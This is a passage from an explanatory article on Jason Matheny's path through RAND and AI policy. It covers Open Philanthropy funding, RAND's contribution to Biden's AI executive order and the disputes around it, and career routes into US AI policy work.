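|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a China center | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Good Ventures |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
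| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school and China center | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy wrote, in explaining the April 2024 gift, that Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. As with CSET, it gave the money as much out of confidence in him as out of confidence in the institution.

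The money gave Open Philanthropy less leverage over RAND as a whole than it had over CSET, where it supplied nearly all the funding. Its two gifts to RAND in 2023 totaled $16 million, less than 5 percent of a year's revenue. The share must have been far larger within RAND's work on AI and biosecurity, and Matheny told Schneider that foundation money was a main reason RAND had as much unrestricted funding as in its early days, or even more. Matheny formally decided how to use the money, but Open Philanthropy could still have influence, because a donor that cares about AI has good reason to give again when it sees its first gift go to AI programs.

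Journalists had begun to trace these connections by late 2023. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* pointed to a RAND report on how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who steals the weights can run or modify the system. Matheny wrote the report with Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and Jeff Alstott, and gifts from Open Philanthropy and others paid for it. Matheny had warned senators about this kind of theft, and Open Philanthropy shared his concern, so it's hard to tell from the outside whether the money changed anyone's mind or just paid people who already agreed.

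A second article, VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, reports that the AI company Cohere disputed the fears about stolen weights. It also repeats an anonymous biosecurity researcher's claim to Politico that funders linked to effective altruism were behind "an epic infiltration" of Washington's policy circles.

### Who wrote the reporting rules?

Matheny told Schneider in 2023 that RAND occasionally got angry letters, and that the political pressure was no worse than in earlier decades. The most serious complaint of his tenure so far arose from something RAND did that autumn.

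On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. The order set its general threshold for those models at 10^26 operations, the number Matheny had given the House four months earlier.

RAND accepts that it helped with Biden's order, but how much is disputed. Most of what is known appears in a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny on September 13, 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations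 for some provisions. Cruz adds that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

These descriptions could both be accurate. Several pages of proposed text are a substantial draft, and they are also an initial recommendation if officials then rewrite them. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final order would settle the matter, but the drafts don't appear to be public.

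Cruz's evidence for an "outsized role" is that the order contains all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott made in Senate testimony. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) gives Alstott's title as senior information scientist, so he is apparently the person Politico meant. The overlap shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Alstott testified on September 19, six weeks before the signing, when much of the order had probably already been drafted. Matheny's June testimony is somewhat better evidence of RAND's influence because it came earlier and included a specific number. Even so, Matheny's staff reportedly did the drafting, and his personal part may have been limited to backing the idea and running the organization.

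Cruz also argued, more broadly, that the order was a way to control speech and that RAND had already helped the administration censor Americans. These charges are the weakest part of the letter. The reporting rules dealt with computing power, safety tests and security, and Matheny had defended them as a way to prevent misuse. Cruz cited two Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, but RAND won them in September 2021 and June 2022, before Matheny arrived. His claim that RAND takes an interest in the subject is better supported. Matheny listed large-scale disinformation among the dangers of AI in March 2023, and Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra suggested in an April 2024 RAND paper that the government set basic requirements for content moderation.

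The other charge was that the order protected big AI companies with ties to RAND. Cruz correctly puts the 2023 gifts at $16 million but wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, however. The economic argument is also doubtful, because a threshold of 10^26 operations put the paperwork on the richest developers, including Anthropic, and exempted almost every start-up. Large companies might still have gained if the rules had later spread to smaller ones, or if customers had treated government oversight as a seal of approval, as Matheny predicted.

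Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role, name everyone who had worked on the order, and list its recent hires from government and any staff paid by other organizations. His party was in the minority on his committee, so he couldn't force an answer on his own. RAND doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

### The Anthropic trust

Cruz also told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This was about nine months out of date.

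The trust is an unusual attempt to keep an AI company from serving only its investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, including Matheny, and the company named them in September 2023 in an announcement that Cruz cited.

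Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023. Anthropic wrote on its company page that he stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). Trustees serve one-year terms, and VentureBeat had already reported that his would end on December 31, so he may simply have declined another. Politico published its story about the executive order the same month, but it isn't clear whether the story influenced his decision.

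Cruz was wrong about September 2024, but Matheny was a trustee in October 2023, when Biden signed an order that RAND had helped to draft and that regulated Anthropic. He had no shares that could gain from the order, but he had a duty to the trust, whose stated purpose was to make the company balance profit against the public interest. A reasonable person could think that this duty fitted well with his work at RAND, or that he should have chosen between them sooner. RAND's policy, printed in a footnote to his testimony, is to avoid "financial and other conflicts of interest" through training, screening and mandatory disclosure. His stated reason for leaving the trust suggests that he came to see at least the potential for a conflict.

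Cruz didn't mention that Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift to RAND, was also a director of Anthropic until 2024. So for a time he and Matheny, who decided how to spend the money, both had a part in governing Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either of them did anything improper, but this is a closer tie than most of those in Cruz's letter.

### After the order

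The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it after he took office in January 2025, and his administration produced an AI Action Plan in its place (Fortune, 2025). Helmus and Chandra had warned that a new president could overturn the order and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Whatever RAND contributed to the federal reporting rules therefore had little time to produce results.

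Criticism of Matheny has continued, though the Washington Examiner's story of April 2026 looked back past RAND to CSET and the Buchanan hire.

RAND cut more than 11 percent of its worldwide staff on October 21, 2025, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) puts the number at 192, of whom 73 worked at the Santa Monica headquarters, including policy analysts, behavioral scientists and engineers. Together, these figures imply that RAND had fewer than 1,750 employees before the cuts.

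Federal budget cuts may have contributed to the layoffs, since RAND depends heavily on government money, but its spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, didn't blame them. He called the layoffs "difficult but necessary" and said that RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier, which suggests that it had also grown faster than it could afford. RAND plans to lease or sell its headquarters because the building can hold 1,150 people and only about 225 have been coming in on an average day since the pandemic.

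## Can others follow the same route?

Matheny gave his fullest career advice in his 2017 talk to effective altruists. He said they didn't need to spend a whole career in government and could accomplish a huge amount in two or five years. He wanted people to keep moving among government, industry, academia and nonprofits, because an agency staffed entirely by people straight out of school can't pick up good practices from elsewhere.

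Matheny was keen on junior jobs at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which helps to set the president's budget request, and with the appropriations committees in Congress, which approve the money. In both places, he said, fairly junior people have a say in multi-billion-dollar decisions. He also suggested reading the biographies of people whose jobs you want and working out which steps were critical.

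That last exercise is hard because a reader can't tell which of Matheny's appointments and awards helped him rise and which came because he had already risen. The biography in doc.surf's *Jason Gaverick Matheny* lists at least half a dozen committees and advisory groups, along with three government awards.

When Statecraft later asked Matheny what had surprised him about the policy world, he said that people advance largely because colleagues trust them, since it can take years to see whether a policy worked and longer to isolate one person's part in it. He therefore advised being kind. Industry and academia can tolerate a brilliant jerk because they can measure what the jerk produces, he said, but policy offices can't. He thought Washington was more like *The West Wing* than *House of Cards*. *AI policy in the US government*, the current guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours,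 is less favorable and describes a culture heavy on networking, status and influence. Both descriptions could be right, since reputation matters most where nobody can measure results.

Matheny also told Statecraft that people overestimate how many others are working on the most important problems. If a few days of research turn up no one working on a problem, it is probably neglected, and a neglected problem is likely to be easier to solve than one that many people have tried and failed to solve. By that reasoning, AI policy is a worse choice for a newcomer in 2026 than it was in 2017, because far more people now work on it.

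### What is a 10 percent chance worth?

Matheny bases his case for junior jobs on an expected-value calculation. He said in 2017 that even a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision "means a billion dollars in expectation".

The multiplication is correct, but the billion is money that someone might influence, which is different from the good they would do. It also leaves out mistakes, and whoever would have had the job otherwise. A fuller version is:

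value added = S × [p(2q − 1) − p′(2q′ − 1)]

Here S is how much better or worse a change makes the decision, p is your chance of changing it, and q is the share of your changes that are improvements. The rest do equal harm, which gives the factor 2q − 1. The marked letters stand for the next-best candidate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a change would make the $10 billion decision better or worse by a tenth, so S is $1 billion. You have a 10 percent chance of changing the decision and are right 80 percent of the time, so your expected contribution is $60 million. The next-best candidate has an 8 percent chance and is right 75 percent of the time, so theirs is $40 million. The difference is $20 million, a fiftieth of Matheny's figure.

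That is still more than almost anyone could give away from a few years' salary, so the argument holds. But it depends heavily on how often you are right. If you are right only 70 percent of the time, you add nothing, even though you have more influence than the other candidate, and below that the public would be better off if you had not taken the job.

How much to subtract for what the next-best candidate would have done depends on the job. Matheny said that government had trouble recruiting for some junior positions with high potential impact. If a job would otherwise stay empty, there is nothing to subtract. If someone else would have taken it, that person may do something useful elsewhere, which reduces the subtraction. White House jobs are among the hardest to get, so the next-best candidate is probably excellent and the subtraction probably larger.

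80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) makes a similar calculation. Dividing a discretionary federal budget of about $1.7 trillion by roughly 4,000 political appointees gives $425 million a year each, while dividing it by all 2.3 million federal employees outside the postal service gives about $700,000. 80,000 Hours treats these figures as more of an upper bound, since an appointee and everyone working under that appointee can't all control the same dollar. Officials told its researchers that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by making remarkable things happen. The group expects the median person on this path to have little social impact, but recommends it because a few might have a great deal. Matheny's argument also relies on the average, so it is probably a poor guide for anyone who would be miserable with the median outcome.

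### Who holds him up as a model?

Few career guides mention Matheny by name. The current 80,000 Hours guide doesn't. An older profile from the same group, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, uses Helen Toner, one of his early hires at CSET, as an example.

Their advice still overlaps with his career. The 2019 guide suggests working as a technical contractor for IARPA or DARPA as a stepping stone to becoming a program manager, and it lists CSET and RAND among the think tanks to consider. Toner, Ben Buchanan and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser commented on the guide, which says that Open Philanthropy is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The guide therefore partly reflects the opinions of people Matheny worked with or took money from, so where it agrees with him, it isn't independent confirmation that his route works.

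80,000 Hours also disagrees with him in places. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one takes so long, although it shares his high opinion of the appropriations committees. Its 2019 guide ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above a similarly senior one in Washington. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a first job doesn't have to involve AI, because knowledge, contacts and credibility matter more.

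Officials interviewed for 80,000 Hours' 2019 guide also suggested finding someone who is rising quickly, winning their trust and becoming indispensable to them. Matheny's colleagues are better examples of this than he is. Dewey Murdick had been at IARPA before he joined CSET. Buchanan went from CSET to the White House when Matheny hired him, and Jeff Alstott worked alongside Matheny in the White House before going to RAND. Working with Matheny may be the most reliable way so far to follow his route, but few people can do that.

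### Ways in, and the cuts of 2025

The main entry routes suit people at different stages:

- **Agency program manager.** Besides a convincing program idea, candidates at IARPA need a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, according to Statecraft. Matheny's typical candidate had a graduate degree in science or engineering and a few years in a lab.
- **A loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.** The candidate must already have an eligible employer that is willing to lend them, so this is mostly a mid-career route.
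- **Horizon fellowship.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technology expertise in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and funds their salaries.
- **RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.** It promised fellows time for research of their own, though RAND has cut its staff since advertising it in 2023.

Most federal jobs require US citizenship, but many think tanks hire non-citizens. A security clearance can take many months, and current marijuana use generally rules one out, even in states where the drug is legal. 80,000 Hours also warns that many posts are partisan, and that even a past donation can tie an applicant to one party.

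The Trump administration's cuts made the federal routes riskier. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* puts the reduction at about 250,000 employees, while Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (2026) counts more than 270,000 departures. AI specialists were especially vulnerable to the cuts. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the new hires were still on probation and easy to dismiss when the cuts began in February 2025. The administration also closed 18F, a small digital services agency. In February 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the government's personnel office to end the Presidential Management Fellows program, which 80,000 Hours had recommended to people with new graduate degrees.

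Donor-funded fellowships are less exposed to federal payroll cuts, as are jobs in Congress, which sets its own budget. Agencies can also still use the law that lets them borrow staff.

Another weakness of short stints is that an office that dislikes a newcomer's project can often just wait for the newcomer to leave. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* adds that agencies struggle to keep technical staff because they offer limited advancement, and that fixed-term appointments fill only some of the gaps. People who take Matheny's advice literally and leave after two years will not be following his route, since he stayed at IARPA for nine years, under two presidents of different parties, and rose from program manager to director.

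### The people who don't get profiled

Readers know about Matheny's career because it went well, which creates a selection bias. For planning purposes, the 2019 guide assumes that about 10 percent of entrants reach a senior role, so 200 people would have to try in order to produce 20 senior officials. If all 200 got a graduate degree, won a fellowship and cultivated a mentor, anyone who studied only the 20 would find these steps in every biography and might conclude that they explain the success, even though the other 180 took the same steps. *My circuitous, undirected path to an EA job* praises the researcher Johannes Haushofer for publishing a CV of failures because of this bias.

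Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 people who had left the top AI job at a federal agency, and found that the job had mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than sending them in a new direction. This is some evidence against the hope that one well-chosen government post will transform a career. But the study covers a short period, because agencies have only had to appoint such officers since Biden's executive order of October 2023, and it includes only people who had already reached the top AI job.

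Travis Hoppe's career may be easier to copy than Matheny's because it didn't depend on anyone founding an institution around him. His changes of employer were also less dramatic. He began as a postdoctoral researcher in protein folding at the National Institutes of Health, moved into data analysis there, and later became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*, he spent 15 years in federal service, including a period at the White House science office, and is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue.

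Estimating how often the route works for policy fellows would require data on what everyone who started a fellowship was doing five years later, and ideally on what the rejected applicants were doing too. The public examples are mostly successes, such as a Horizon fellow whom the Senate Commerce Committee later hired full-time, so they show only that the route can work.

Several of Matheny's advantages came from timing. IARPA was about three years old when he joined, and a young agency has fewer established programs and fewer people ahead of you. His superiors were willing to back forecasting research before they were convinced it would work. Matheny told Statecraft that he was lucky to have such bosses, and named James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, among those who protected the research. Soon after he left IARPA, Open Philanthropy was ready to fund a new center under his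 direction. Probably few donors would do that, and a second center would have had to compete with CSET.

Matheny's degrees are easier to copy, but expensive. *Jason Matheny Biography* lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's in public health from Johns Hopkins, an MBA from Duke and a bachelor's in art history from Chicago. Credentials matter in Washington because officials have to judge strangers quickly, so the graduate degrees probably helped, though it's much less clear that he needed all three.

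### What a visible backer costs

In 2017, Matheny told effective altruists that they were "nowhere near the saturation point" in government jobs. By 2023, enough of them, or of people who shared a funder with them, worked in Washington to attract press coverage. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The article called Matheny "a luminary in the effective altruist community".

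Its critics had two objections. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more concerned that focusing on extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and lost privacy, and that licensing advanced AI would entrench the companies able to comply.

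Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct them to particular offices. Both noted that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

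The reply about selection is only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. A program can accept people of every opinion and still attract mostly those who agree with its founders. The comparison with other fellowships is more convincing, but a scientific association with many members is a different kind of backer from a foundation with one main donor and a definite view about AI.

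Senate offices offered a simpler defense, that the senator makes the decisions and experienced staff supervise the fellow. That is surely true, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for taking such a job, which is that busy politicians rely on junior people who know the subject. If fellows have enough influence to justify the career, the public has a reasonable interest in who pays them. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This seems a modest request, and Horizon already met part of it by listing fellows and their placements on its website.

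Matheny recommended moving between sectors as a way to spread knowledge, but such moves now draw suspicion. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public list of former Biden officials who moved into AI (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, went the other way. He started on a Monday as head of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the White House reportedly forced him out that Thursday, partly over his time at Anthropic. According to the 2019 guide, moving from an AI company into government would be relatively easy.

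The guides warn about some of this. The 2019 one says that a mistake by one person from a small community like effective altruism can damage the others, and 80,000 Hours now lists tying AI safety to one ideological camp, which would make it easier to dismiss, among the dangers of government work. A newcomer can reduce the risk by having more than one funder and being open about all of them. Zwetsloot's own answer was that government offices should employ permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and he hoped programs like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.
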